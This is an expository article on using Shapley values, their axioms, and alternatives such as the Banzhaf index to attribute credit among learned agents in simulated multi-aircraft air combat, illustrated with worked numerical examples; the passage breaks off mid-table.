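# Shapley Values for Explaining Joint Decisions in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning: The Case of Simulated Air Combat

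## Simulated air combat teams and the question of who drove a decision

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, several programs called agents learn by trial and error to act in a shared environment. Simulated air combat is one of its test beds. Each agent usually flies one aircraft, and a team of them tries to destroy an opposing team. Training encodes the team's tactics in the weights of neural networks, so an analyst who watches a coordinated manoeuvre cannot look up the reason for it. The analyst may still want to know which aircraft or which piece of information drove the manoeuvre. One possible way to answer such questions is the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a group's result among its members.

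Learned agents have begun to fly real aircraft. In July 2026 the US defence research agency DARPA (2026) reported test flights in which an AI agent controlled a modified F-16 while a pilot on board monitored it. Multi-aircraft flights were still to come. In October, according to AIN's *Sweden's Saab Lifts Lid on AI Fighter Agent Development* (2026), Saab called its agents ready for operational deployment after about two years of trials on a Gripen E fighter. Published research on teams uses simpler settings. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Air Combat*, Pierron and Lahire (2026) found that most studies assume simplified sensing and communication, and that teams of mixed aircraft remain largely unexplored.

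### How a team of policies learns

Reinforcement learning runs as a loop, which Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel (2026), in *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems*, set out in plain terms. At each time step an agent receives an observation, a list of numbers such as the range and bearing to a target (each number is a feature). Its policy, usually a neural network, maps the observation to a probability for every available action. The agent acts, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward, a number that scores the result. A learning algorithm then adjusts the policy. What it tries to increase is the return, the discounted sum of rewards up to the end of the episode:

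$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \cdots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. A value function gives the expected return from a state. Many systems train a network called the critic to estimate this value, alongside the policy network, which is called the actor. When an action leads to a higher return than the critic estimated, the update makes that action more probable.

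All the agents on a team act in the same time step, and the next state depends on their joint action, so the same turn by the same aircraft can succeed or fail depending on what its teammates do. Because the teammates are also still learning, each agent trains in an environment that keeps changing. The usual remedy is centralized training with decentralized execution, which *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) describes as the most common arrangement. During training, the critic can use the full state and every agent's action. During execution, each policy receives only its own agent's observation, and the critic is removed or ignored, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

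This has a consequence for anyone who wants to explain teamwork. Given their observations, the agents draw their actions independently:

$$\pi(a^1,\dots,a^n \mid o) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \pi^i(a^i \mid o^i)$$

No aircraft can base its turn on the turn a teammate is making at that instant. Any coordination must come from what the policies learned together in training and from what each aircraft can observe of the others.

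### A simulated team with a commander

In *Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Selmonaj, Szehr and colleagues (2025) built a simulator in which aircraft fight within visual range at a constant altitude, so all movement is two-dimensional. There are two types of aircraft, and each team has at least one of each.

| | First type (AC1) | Second type (AC2) |
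|---|---|---|
| Fastest turn | 5° per second | 3.5° per second |
| Speed | 100–900 knots | 100–600 knots |
| Cannon range | 2 km | 4.5 km |
| Chance of a hit inside the cannon's cone | 70% | 85% |
| Rockets | yes | no |

Low-level policies control the aircraft. Each aircraft type has a fight policy and an escape policy, four in all, shared by every aircraft of that type. The AC1 fight policy takes 27 numbers as input. Twelve describe the aircraft itself, including its position, speed, ammunition and angles to the target, nine describe the nearest opponent, and six describe the nearest teammate. The AC2 fight policy takes only 25 because AC2 has no rockets. The policy outputs a change of heading (up to 90° either way, in steps of 15°), one of nine speeds, and a decision whether to fire each weapon, giving 468 possible actions for AC1 and 234 for AC2.

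The fight policy earns between 1 and 2 points for a kill. It loses 2 points if an opponent destroys its aircraft or its aircraft destroys a teammate, and 5 points if its aircraft leaves the map. The escape policy receives only the penalties.

A commander policy sits above these policies. It runs separately for each aircraft rather than drawing up one plan for the whole team. It takes in data about that aircraft, its two nearest opponents and its two nearest teammates, and outputs one of three orders: escape, attack the first of the two opponents, or attack the second. The order stands until a time limit expires or an event occurs, such as the loss of an aircraft, and then the commander policy runs again.

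Selmonaj and colleagues first trained the low-level policies in 2-vs-2 fights against increasingly difficult opponents: stationary targets, random movers, scripted fighters and finally earlier versions of the learned policies. They froze those policies and then trained the commander in 3-vs-3 fights. In 1,000 test engagements at 3-vs-3, the team won 63.7%, lost 16.2% and drew the rest. When the commander could only order "attack" or "escape", without picking the target, the win rate fell to 53.5%. The best version with one central network commanding all the aircraft won 60.6%, a difference barely distinguishable from chance with 1,000 engagements per version. Teams of two to five aircraft won more than half their engagements against equal numbers, while most fights at 10-vs-10 and 15-vs-15 ended in draws.

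The opposing aircraft had no commander and chose at random between fighting and fleeing, with odds of about three to one, so the win rates measure learned command against random command. They are weak evidence of how the team would fare against a competent enemy.

*Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Selmonaj, Del Rio and colleagues, 2025) describes a three-dimensional successor with realistic flight physics for F-16s and A-4s, cannon as the only weapon, and three low-level policies (attack, engage, defend). The system won 90% of its 3-vs-3 engagements and 83% at 10-vs-10. These figures are not comparable with the 2D results because the weapons, opponents and time limits differ. One design choice that matters for explanation is that only the 3D system's commander policy receives information about a teammate, while the low-level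 policies receive data only on their own aircraft and the nearest enemy.

*Towards Human Engagement with Realistic AI Combat Pilots* (Selmonaj, Del Rio and colleagues, 2025) describes how the same group also connected its agents to VR-Forces, a simulator used by defence organisations, where people can fly with or against them. A pilot with such a wingman would want to know why it turned. According to the 2D study, the commander's choices are hard to explain because they depend on the scenario and on what the low-level policies do between orders. The 3D study leaves it to later work to analyse when the commander picks each option.

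### Why a coordinated move is hard to explain

In a hypothetical engagement, one aircraft, the decoy, crosses in front of an opponent, which turns to follow it. A teammate, the shooter, then moves in behind the opponent and destroys it. A human observer would probably credit both the decoy and the shooter, but that answer is surprisingly hard to get from the numbers the system produces.

The rewards do not show how much each aircraft contributed. Under the individual scheme above, the shooter collects the points and the decoy gets nothing. Many systems share rewards instead. *DRG-MAPPO* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), for example, gives the whole team a common reward for kills, losses and the final result, and adds individual terms for position and for avoiding missiles. Sharing rewards the decoy, but it gives just as much to a third aircraft that spent the fight on the far side of the map.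 Selmonaj and colleagues tried giving each aircraft half of its teammates' rewards on top of its own, and this performed worst of the three reward schemes they tested. AC1 collected more reward than before and AC2 less, which they read as a sign of the credit assignment problem, the difficulty of working out how much each agent contributed to a team result. They tried only one sharing fraction, so the result is weak evidence against sharing in general, but it does show the problem occurring in this simulator.

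Simultaneous action makes it harder to tell which aircraft drove a decision. A team of two AC1s and one AC2 has about 51 million possible joint actions at every time step, and the effects of individual actions do not simply add up. For example, if two AC2s hold the same opponent in their cannon cones and fire together, and their shots are independent, the chance of a kill is $1 - 0.15^2$, or 97.75%. Removing either aircraft lowers the chance only to 85%. Measured by removal, each aircraft therefore contributes 12.75 percentage points, and the two contributions sum to about a quarter of the 97.75% chance that the pair produced.

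Delayed rewards also make it hard to credit early moves. Training used a discount factor of 0.95, so a reward that arrives 50 time steps after a move counts for less than 8% of its full value in the return from that move. Episodes run to hundreds of steps. If the decoy turned early, the turn's later benefits barely affect the return or a critic's learned estimate of it.

Finally, the opponent reacts. An opponent that flies the fight policy without a commander receives data on only one enemy, the nearest. An aircraft can therefore pull an opponent out of position just by being the closest, without firing or doing anything else that looks like a contribution. Deleting the decoy's track from a recording and leaving the other tracks unchanged can't show what the decoy added, because without it the opponent would have flown somewhere else, and so would the shooter.

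### Three questions that are easy to confuse

"Which aircraft was responsible?" can mean at least two things, and a third question often gets mixed in with them.

An analyst deciding which aircraft type to buy more of, or which policy to retrain, may want to know which aircraft mattered to results over many engagements. Shapley values would then divide an average, such as the win rate over 1,000 fights, among the aircraft. Selmonaj and colleagues partly answer this question by counting kills and losses by type. They find AC1 ahead, most likely because of its rockets and agility. But a kill count gives no credit to decoys, and it does not show how many fights the team would have won with a different aircraft in AC1's place.

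Someone reviewing a single engagement wants to know which aircraft's action drove a particular decision or outcome. To find out, they have to start from one recorded state and work out what would have happened if one of the aircraft had acted differently. Averages are a poor guide because AC1 may be the stronger type over a thousand fights and still have been irrelevant to the kill at minute two of this one. The reviewer also has to distinguish between explaining the outcome (the opponent was shot down) and explaining the team's choice (two aircraft converged on the same target), since a deliberate, well-coordinated choice may not affect the outcome.

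The remaining question is which observation drove a single aircraft's action. Here, features share the credit for the policy's output, such as the probability of a hard left turn. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the standard set-up, with the state as input, the action as output and the policy as the model to explain. A hierarchical system has two such models per aircraft, so the analyst has to specify whether to explain the commander's order or the turn that the fight policy made under that order.

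The last two questions are easy to confuse because teammates appear as features. Six of the inputs to the shooter's fight policy describe its nearest teammate, in this case the decoy. If those six weigh heavily in the shooter's decision to turn, its policy was responding to the decoy's position. Whether the decoy contributed to the kill is a separate question, since it could have done so just by drawing the opponent away, without affecting the shooter's policy.

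### Explaining a policy and training one

Much of the literature on dividing credit among agents is about training. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) notes that under a shared reward, the learning algorithm updates all agents as if they had contributed equally, even when one of them contributed most. It therefore compares the joint outcome with the outcome when one agent is removed and the others stay fixed, and bases that agent's reward on the difference. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) uses Shapley values for the same purpose.

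Training credits can be calculated with the same arithmetic as an explanation, but they are judged by a different standard. A training credit is good if it makes the team perform better, and a crude or biased one may do that very well. In the air combat study, the individual scheme that gives decoys no credit produced the best results, but it would be a bad account of who won the fight. An explanation leaves the finished policies unchanged and has to be true of them. This also makes the critic an awkward basis for an explanation. It provides convenient estimates of how well a team is doing, but it plays no part in choosing actions once training is over, and its estimates may be wrong.

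### What makes an explanation faithful

An explanation can be convincing and still misdescribe the model. *Faithful Action-unit Causal Reasoning for Counterfactually Faithful Emotion Explanations* (2026), a study from a different field, makes the usual distinction between a merely plausible explanation and a faithful one, which reflects the model's true reasoning. True reasoning is hard to test in a neural network, so several recent definitions use prediction instead. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) holds that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) calls for claims that anyone can check by running the model on an edited state.

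In air combat, a faithful explanation correctly predicts how the policies or the outcome would change under a stated intervention. If the explanation is that the aircraft turned because the opponent was close, the same policy should be less likely to turn when the opponent is farther away. An analyst can test this by giving the policy the altered observation. If the explanation is that the decoy drove the kill, kills should become rarer when the decoy does something else. Testing this takes many rollouts (simulated engagements run with the same fixed policies) because hits are partly a matter of chance.

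The result of testing the claim about the decoy depends on the intervention. One analyst might make the decoy fly straight, while another might remove it from the map. In the first case, the opponent may well keep chasing it, since it may still be the nearest enemy. In the second, the opponent has to target another aircraft. The chance of a kill could drop in one test and hold steady in the other, and both results would be correct. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) makes the general point formally by showing that three criteria of faithfulness can rank the same explanations in different orders.

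The definition in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) requires the scores to predict the effects of a given family of interventions to within a set tolerance. It also requires the model to have encountered such altered states in training. This second condition is easy to violate in this simulator because the fight policy receives both the coordinates of the two aircraft and the distance between them. If an analyst changes the distance to 2 km but leaves the coordinates 20 km apart, the network will still output a turn, even though no engagement could have produced that observation.

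## The Shapley value and its axioms

Removing one aircraft at a time gives the two AC2s that fire together too little credit, because each can achieve most of the result alone. An analyst also has to measure what each aircraft adds when the other is missing. In 1953 the American mathematician Lloyd Shapley published a rule that does this for groups of any size.

### The game and the formula

A cooperative game consists of a set of players $N$ and a characteristic function $v$, which assigns a number $v(C)$ to every subset $C$ of the players. Each subset is called a coalition, and the empty coalition has the value 0. Game theorists usually take $v(C)$ to be the money that the members of $C can earn together and then divide among themselves. For a team of aircraft, $v(C)$ can be the probability of winning when only the aircraft in $C$ count as present, and each aircraft's share is the part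 of that probability credited to it.

When player $i$ joins a coalition $C$, the change $v(C\cup\{i\})-v(C)$ is that player's marginal contribution to $C$. It usually depends on who is already there. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, deals with this by taking the contribution a player can expect to make to a randomly formed coalition. Hart, in *Classical Cooperative Theory II*, pictures the players entering a room one by one in random order. Each player gets credit for the change in $v$ at the moment of entry, and the Shapley value is the average of that credit over all $n!$ orders of the $n$ players:

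$$\phi_i(v)=\frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\left[v(P_i^{\pi}\cup\{i\})-v(P_i^{\pi})\right]$$

Here $\pi$ runs over the orders and $P_i^{\pi}$ is the set of players who enter before $i$ in order $\pi$.

Many orders put the same coalition ahead of player $i$. The members of $C$ can enter in $k!$ different orders, where $k=|C|$ is their number, and the players who come after $i$ can enter in $(n-k-1)!$ orders. Grouping the orders by coalition gives the second form of the formula, a weighted sum over all coalitions that leave out $i$:

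$$\phi_i(v)=\sum_{C\not\ni i} w_k\left[v(C\cup\{i\})-v(C)\right],\qquad w_k=\frac{k!\,(n-k-1)!}{n!}$$

The weights add up to 1, and every coalition size gets the same total weight. In a team of three, an aircraft's contribution to the empty coalition has weight 1/3, its contribution to each coalition of one teammate has weight 1/6, and its contribution to the coalition of both teammates has weight 1/3.

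The two AC2s can enter in only two orders. Each aircraft adds 85 percentage points to the chance of a kill when it enters first and 12.75 when it enters second. Its Shapley value is the average, 48.875 points, and the two values add up to the full 97.75.

### A worked example with three aircraft

In an invented engagement, a team consists of a shooter (L), a sensor aircraft (S) that finds targets for the shooter, and a decoy (D) that draws opponents away. Only the shooter carries weapons. The win probabilities for the eight coalitions are:

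| Aircraft present | none | L | S | D | LS | LD | SD | LSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win probability | 0 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.90 |

The three aircraft can enter in six orders. The table shows how much each one adds.

| Order of entry | Shooter adds | Sensor adds | Decoy adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| L, S, D | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| L, D, S | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| S, L, D | 0.60 | 0 | 0.30 |
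| S, D, L | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| D, L, S | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0 |
| D, S, L | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 3.50 | 1.10 | 0.80 |
| Shapley value (total ÷ 6) | 0.583 | 0.183 | 0.133 |

Every row adds up to 0.90, and so do the three averages. The sensor and the decoy add nothing when they join before the shooter, because an unarmed team can't win. But they help each other. The sensor adds 0.30 to the shooter alone but 0.40 to the shooter and decoy together, presumably because a shooter that nobody is chasing can make better use of the target data.

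### The four axioms

Averaging over orders sounds reasonable, but so do plenty of other ways of dividing 0.90 among three aircraft. The usual argument for this one is that no other rule has a certain set of properties, or axioms. Serrano (2007), in *Cooperative Games*, lists four:

| Axiom | Condition |
|---|---|
| Efficiency | $\sum_{i\in N}\phi_i(v)=v(N)$ |
| Symmetry | If $v(C\cup\{i\})=v(C\cup\{j\})$ for every $C$ containing neither $i$ nor $j$, then $\phi_i(v)=\phi_j(v)$ |
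| Null player | If $v(C\cup\{i\})=v(C)$ for every $C$, then $\phi_i(v)=0$ |
| Additivity | $\phi_i(v+w)=\phi_i(v)+\phi_i(w)$ for any two games $v$ and $w$ with the same players |

Shapley himself listed three axioms. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Shapley value*, his efficiency axiom requires the players who matter to share the whole amount among themselves, so null players get nothing.

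For the three aircraft, efficiency means that the scores add up to the team's win probability of 0.90. Serrano points out that the name "efficiency" fits only superadditive games, in which two separate groups never lose by merging: $v(A)+v(B)\le v(A\cup B)$. Win and kill probabilities often break this condition. The two AC2s have an 85% chance each, so their merged team would need at least a 170% chance, which is impossible. A third aircraft can even make a team worse, for example by hitting a teammate. The axiom still applies, and the scores add up to the full team's lower win probability, possibly with a negative score for the aircraft that caused the harm.

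Symmetry means that two aircraft get the same score if they would add the same value to every group of the other aircraft. Their type and their place in the formation affect their scores only through $v$. Two AC1s with identical policies may still get different scores, because one may start much closer to the enemy.

Under the null player axiom, an aircraft that doesn't change any coalition's chances scores zero. A straggler on the far side of the map would be a null player, provided that it also makes no difference when some or all of its teammates are missing. However, an aircraft can also score zero without being a null player. In a team of two, an aircraft scores zero if it adds 10 points when it enters first and subtracts 10 points when it enters second.

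Additivity requires an aircraft's score for the sum of two games to equal the sum of its scores for each game. If $v$ is the probability of a win and $w$ the probability of a draw, then $v+w$ is the probability of not losing, and each aircraft's score for not losing must equal its score for wins plus its score for draws. Likewise, an aircraft's score for the average result of 1,000 fights is the average of its scores in the individual fights. The axiom doesn't help with measures that aren't sums, such as a team's ratio of kills to losses. An analyst can't calculate the Shapley values for that ratio from the scores for kills and the scores for losses.

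Additivity is the hardest of the four axioms to defend as fair. Serrano calls it a mathematical property that keeps the solution simple to compute. The proof also relies on it more than on the other three.

### Why only one rule satisfies all four

The Shapley value satisfies the axioms. In any single order, the players' contributions add up to $v(N)$ because the intermediate values cancel, so their averages over all orders also add up to $v(N)$. Equally useful players have the same average, null players have an average of zero, and the formula is linear in $v$.

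Proving that no other rule satisfies the axioms is harder. Hart's sketch of the proof breaks the game into simple pieces called unanimity games. In the unanimity game $u_T$, a coalition has the value 1 if it contains every member of the group $T$, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the value is $c$ instead of 1. Players outside $T$ are null players and get nothing. Players inside $T$ are equally useful, so by symmetry they get equal shares, and by efficiency those shares add up to $c$. The axioms therefore require each member of $T$ to get $c/|T|$.

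Every game is a sum of such pieces, $v=\sum_T c_T u_T$, with exactly one possible set of coefficients:

$$c_T=\sum_{R\subseteq T}(-1)^{|T|-|R|}\,v(R)$$

The coefficient $c_T$ is the part of $v(T)$ that no smaller group within $T$ accounts for. Additivity then fixes the score in the whole game as the sum of the scores in the pieces:

$$\phi_i(v)=\sum_{T\ni i}\frac{c_T}{|T|}$$

In the example, only four of the seven coefficients differ from zero.

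| Group $T$ | Coefficient $c_T$ | Share for each member |
|---|---|---|
| L | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| LS | 0.60 − 0.30 = 0.30 | 0.15 |
| LD | 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.20 | 0.10 |
| LSD | 0.90 − 0.60 − 0.50 + 0.30 = 0.10 | 0.033 |

The sensor belongs to LS and LSD, so it scores 0.15 + 0.033 = 0.183, as before. The coefficients are often more informative than the scores. They show that the shooter can win 30% of fights alone, that the sensor adds 30 percentage points and the decoy 20, and that having all three adds another 10. Coefficients can also be negative. For the two AC2s, the pair's coefficient is 0.9775 − 0.85 − 0.85 = −0.7225 because the two aircraft do the same job, and this overlap lowers each aircraft's score by half that amount.

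An analyst who has a single $v$, measured for one team, doesn't need to accept the axioms for every conceivable game to arrive at the Shapley value. Neyman (1989), in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*, proves that it is enough to apply them to the subgames of $v$, meaning the games that remain when some players are left out, and to the sums and differences of those subgames. An analyst who rejects additivity even for these games can still avoid the Shapley value.

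### Young's alternative to additivity

The mathematician and economist Peyton Young found a way to do without additivity. Young (1982), in *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity*, keeps efficiency and symmetry and replaces both the null player axiom and additivity with a condition called strong monotonicity. (The journal version of the result came out in 1985.) If

$$v(C\cup\{i\})-v(C)\;\ge\; w(C\cup\{i\})-w(C)\quad\text{for every } C \text{ without } i,$$

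then $\phi_i(v)\ge\phi_i(w)$. A player who contributes at least as much to every coalition in one game as in another must not get a lower score. The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies all three conditions.

Young notes that the proof uses only part of this condition, namely that a player's score must depend only on that player's own marginal contributions. Hart and Serrano call this weaker condition marginality. Together with symmetry and efficiency, it implies the null player axiom. In a game where every coalition has the value 0, symmetry and efficiency give every player a score of 0. A null player in any other game has the same marginal contributions as in that game, all 0, so by marginality it must also get a score of 0.

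The rest of the proof is an induction on the number of unanimity games in the sum. Young's version takes extra care to keep every game superadditive, but Serrano's statement of the theorem doesn't have that restriction, so the proof here leaves that step out. The induction assumes that the rule gives the Shapley value for all games with fewer terms in the sum. If player $i$ is outside some group $T$ in the sum, deleting the term $c_T u_T$ doesn't change any of $i$'s marginal contributions, so $i$'s score is the same as in the smaller game, where it is the Shapley value. The remaining players belong to every group in the sum and are equally useful, so they split whatever remains equally, which also gives each of them the Shapley value.

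In the three-aircraft example, the sensor does not belong to L or LD, so its score depends only on the pieces for the other two groups. Similarly, the decoy's score does not depend on the pieces for L and LS. The shooter belongs to all four groups and gets the remainder, 0.90 − 0.183 − 0.133 ≈ 0.583.

Strong monotonicity is useful to anyone who retrains aircraft one at a time. If the new decoy policy adds at least as much as the old one to every group of teammates, the decoy's score can't fall. Improving the full team is not enough to guarantee this. Suppose a new decoy policy raises the full team's win probability from 0.90 to 0.92 but works badly without a sensor, so that $v(LD)$ drops from 0.50 to 0.40. The decoy's score falls from 0.133 to 0.10/6 + 0.32/3, or 0.123, even though its new policy makes the full team win more often.

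Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, found the same problem in dividing blame for poor results. The Shapley value lacks a property they call performance monotonicity, which means that an agent should never get more blame for switching to a policy that improves the team's result while the other agents keep theirs. This flaw matters if the scores will serve as incentives, and rather less if they are only meant to describe a finished team.

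Hart describes another way to derive the formula, which comes from Roger Myerson and from Hart's own work with Andreu Mas-Colell. It combines efficiency with a balance condition, which requires $i$'s score to change by the same amount when $j$ leaves the game as $j$'s score does when $i$ leaves. Without the sensor, the shooter's score would fall by 0.183 to 0.40. Without the shooter, the sensor's score would also fall by 0.183, to zero. The losses are equal even though the shooter can fight alone and the sensor can't, because the Shapley value splits the value of every partnership equally among its members.

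### Leave-one-out scores and the Banzhaf index

Two simpler measures often appear alongside the Shapley value. The leave-one-out score is the change in $v$ when one player leaves the full team, $v(N)-v(N\setminus\{i\})$. In terms of the room, it assumes that every player enters last. The Banzhaf index is the plain average of a player's marginal contributions over all coalitions of the others:

$$\beta_i(v)=\frac{1}{2^{\,n-1}}\sum_{C\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\left[v(C\cup\{i\})-v(C)\right]$$

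The Banzhaf index comes from the study of voting. *Mathematical Properties of the Banzhaf Power Index* (1979) explains that the index depends on the number of ways a voter can swing the outcome, while the Shapley value for voting games depends on the number of orders in which that voter is pivotal.

| | Shooter | Sensor | Decoy | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 0.583 | 0.183 | 0.133 | 0.900 |
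| Leave-one-out score | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 1.60 |
| Banzhaf index | 0.575 | 0.175 | 0.125 | 0.875 |

All three measures rank the aircraft in the same order here, but their sums differ because they divide the unanimity pieces differently. The leave-one-out score gives each member of a group the whole of $c_T$, so it counts the value of a pair twice and the value of a trio three times. The Shapley value divides $c_T$ equally among the group's members. The Banzhaf index gives each member $c_T/2^{|T|-1}$, which matches the Shapley value for single aircraft and pairs, but for a trio the shares add up to only three quarters of $c_T$. The missing 0.025 in the table is a quarter of the 0.10 bonus for having all three aircraft. The gap can be much wider for larger teams. If five aircraft can win only together, each has a Banzhaf index of 1/16, and the five add up to less than a third of the value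 of the win.

In the same situation, leave-one-out scores are too high. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, in *The Shapley Value*, use the case where the full team has a value of 1 and every smaller group has a value of 0. Each player then has a leave-one-out score of 1, so the scores can't serve as shares of a total of 1. When players duplicate each other, as the two AC2s do, the scores are too low.

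Shapley's 1967 paper contains a starker case, a market in which a left glove and a right glove are worth a dollar together and nothing apart. The air combat equivalent would be a team with one sensor and two shooters, where a kill needs the sensor and one shooter. Removing either shooter changes nothing, so both have leave-one-out scores of zero even though the team can't win without at least one of them. The Shapley value gives each shooter 1/6 and the sensor 2/3. With only one shooter, it would give the shooter and the sensor 1/2 each, so adding a second shooter lowers the first one's score to 1/6 even though it flies the same way. The Banzhaf index gives each shooter 1/4 and the sensor 3/4, which adds up to more than the total value of 1. Triantafyllou and colleagues warn that the index can exceed the total in the same way when they use it to assign blame.

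The Banzhaf index does not satisfy efficiency. Neyman, Dubey and Weber (1981), in *Value Theory without Efficiency*, describe all the rules that satisfy Shapley's other axioms, and both the Banzhaf index and the leave-one-out score are among them. Whether efficiency is useful depends on the question. If the decoy stayed at home, the team's win probability would fall by 0.30, not 0.133, so the leave-one-out score is the one needed to predict the effect of its absence. Dividing the 0.90 among the aircraft requires efficiency, because the shares must add up to 0.90.

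### The axioms do not choose the game

The axioms determine how to divide $v(N)$ for a given $v$, but they do not restrict what $v$ measures. In the invented engagement, the analyst might care about detecting the enemy rather than winning. If the sensor detects the enemy in 80% of fights, the other aircraft never do, and $v$ is the probability of detection, then the sensor scores 0.80 and the shooter scores zero. These scores and the ones based on winning both satisfy all four axioms, even though they describe the same aircraft in the same fights.

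Published studies of teams of agents define $v$ in very different ways. Triantafyllou and colleagues count an agent as a member of the coalition when it switches to the best policy available to it, while agents outside the coalition keep their existing policies. Their $v$ is the resulting improvement in the team's expected return, so the Shapley value divides blame for falling short of the best possible result. Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, measure how much of a single action's effect on the outcome passes through each agent's later decisions. In their simulated hospital case, a treatment that failed would have had an 82% chance of success if the clinician had overruled the AI assistant at one step. About 46% of that effect passes through the later decisions of the clinician and the AI, and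 the Shapley value divides this part between them. The rest passes through the patient's condition.

In the 1967 paper, Shapley defines $v(C)$ as the amount a coalition can be sure of winning whatever the other players do, and he warns that a single number per coalition does not always describe the game adequately. Win probabilities in a simulator don't meet his definition because they depend on the opponents, who aren't players in the game. The 0.90 in the example holds against one enemy policy. A better enemy might ignore the decoy, which would change the scores as well as the total.

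Shapley values also depend on what the missing aircraft do. An analyst can estimate $v(LSD)=0.90$ by running the team as it is. The smaller teams never flew, so to simulate them the analyst first has to decide whether an absent decoy is missing from the map, flies straight ahead or does something else.

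## What it means for an aircraft to be absent

The decision affects seven of the eight win probabilities in the three-aircraft example, because all but $v(LSD)$ involve at least one absent aircraft. Until the analyst makes this decision, $v$ is undefined for those seven coalitions, so the Shapley values are undefined too.

Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agents That Matter*, make this choice part of the definition of the game. They studied teams of language models, but the definition works just as well for aircraft. Each agent $i$ has its own policy $\pi^i$ and a reference policy $b^i$, which it follows when it counts as absent. The value of a coalition is the average result when its members follow their own policies and all other agents follow the reference:

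$$v_b(C)=\mathbb{E}\left[\,g(\tau)\;\middle|\;\text{agent } i \text{ follows } \pi^i \text{ if } i\in C \text{ and } b^i \text{ if } i\notin C\,\right]$$

Here $\tau$ is the record of one rollout and $g$ turns it into a number, such as 1 for a win and 0 for anything else. The average runs over starting positions and chance events.

With most references, a team in which everyone is absent still wins some fights, so the empty coalition no longer has the value 0. The Shapley formula uses only differences in $v$, so the calculation stays the same, but the scores now add up to the team's gain over the all-reference team:

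$$\sum_{i\in N}\phi_i=v_b(N)-v_b(\varnothing)$$

An aircraft whose learned policy behaves exactly like its reference therefore scores zero, however much the team depends on it. A negative score means that the aircraft generally does worse than its reference would, not necessarily that it harms the team.

### Six ways to leave an aircraft out

| What the absent aircraft does | What its score measures | What may be new to the other policies |
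|---|---|---|
| It is missing from the simulation | The value of sending the aircraft at all | Being outnumbered from the start |
| It flies straight on and never fires | The value of its actions, given its presence | A teammate that never reacts |
| It acts at random | The value of its training | A teammate that turns and fires erratically |
| It follows a teammate's policy | The value of having a policy of its own | Two aircraft playing the same role |
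| It follows a script | The value of the learned policy over the script | A teammate with different tactics |
| It is missing, and the others retrain | Its value to a team that can adapt | Nothing, but they are no longer the same policies |

Deletion is closest to the everyday meaning of absence and suits an analyst who is deciding how many aircraft to send, but it greatly disturbs the remaining policies. In the two-dimensional simulator of Selmonaj and colleagues, the AC1 fight policy's six teammate inputs still need values, and a zero could mean a teammate at zero distance. The fight policies probably had some practice flying alone after losing a teammate, but they trained in 2-vs-2 fights and so never faced more than two opponents. An aircraft that starts a 3-vs-3 engagement alone faces three. Its win probability may be low because one aircraft is weak against three, or because its policy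 handles an unfamiliar situation badly, and the Shapley value can't separate these causes.

An aircraft that does nothing can hold its heading and its fire, but the analyst still has to choose one of the simulator's nine speeds for it. If it flies straight for long enough, it will leave the map. Until then it remains a target, so an "absent" decoy can still work as a decoy, and its score measures only what its manoeuvres add.

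Random actions are an even stranger way to represent absence. If every action is equally likely, the aircraft fires each of its weapons at half of all time steps and changes course by up to 90° at each step. Aircraft in this simulator can destroy their own teammates, so the rest of the team may have to avoid fire from the absent aircraft as well as from the enemy. The fight policies were trained with randomly moving aircraft only as opponents.

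A teammate's policy does not work as the reference for an absent aircraft in this simulator, because all aircraft of one type share the same fight policy. Giving one AC1 the policy of another changes nothing, so both would score zero. AC1 and AC2 can't exchange policies either, because their inputs and actions differ. A teammate's policy is a sensible reference if each aircraft has learned its own role.

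If a scripted pilot flies each absent aircraft, every coalition is a team that could actually fly, with some learned and some scripted members. That makes the scores easy to interpret if the script is what an operator would fall back on. The scores still depend on how good the script is, and the learned policies may never have flown alongside it.

Retraining the remaining aircraft solves the problem of unfamiliar situations. For three aircraft, it takes six more training runs, one for each smaller team. Two runs with the same settings can produce different tactics, so part of a marginal contribution may be due to chance in training. The larger objection is that retraining replaces the policies the analyst set out to explain. A faithful explanation has to predict how those existing policies would behave, so retraining is more useful for planning a force than for explaining one.

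### The three aircraft with a scripted pilot

The win probabilities in the first example fit deletion, since a team without the shooter had no weapons and never won. Now suppose that a scripted pilot takes over any absent aircraft, with the same airframe and the same weapons. The invented figures become:

| Aircraft flown by learned policies | none | L | S | D | LS | LD | SD | LSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
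| Others deleted | 0 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Others scripted | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.90 |

Three scripted pilots win 40% of their fights, which leaves a gain of 0.50 to divide among the learned policies. The next table shows how much each learned policy adds when it replaces the script.

| Already flown by learned policies | Weight | Shooter adds | Sensor adds | Decoy adds |
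|---|---|---|---|---|
| No aircraft | 1/3 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
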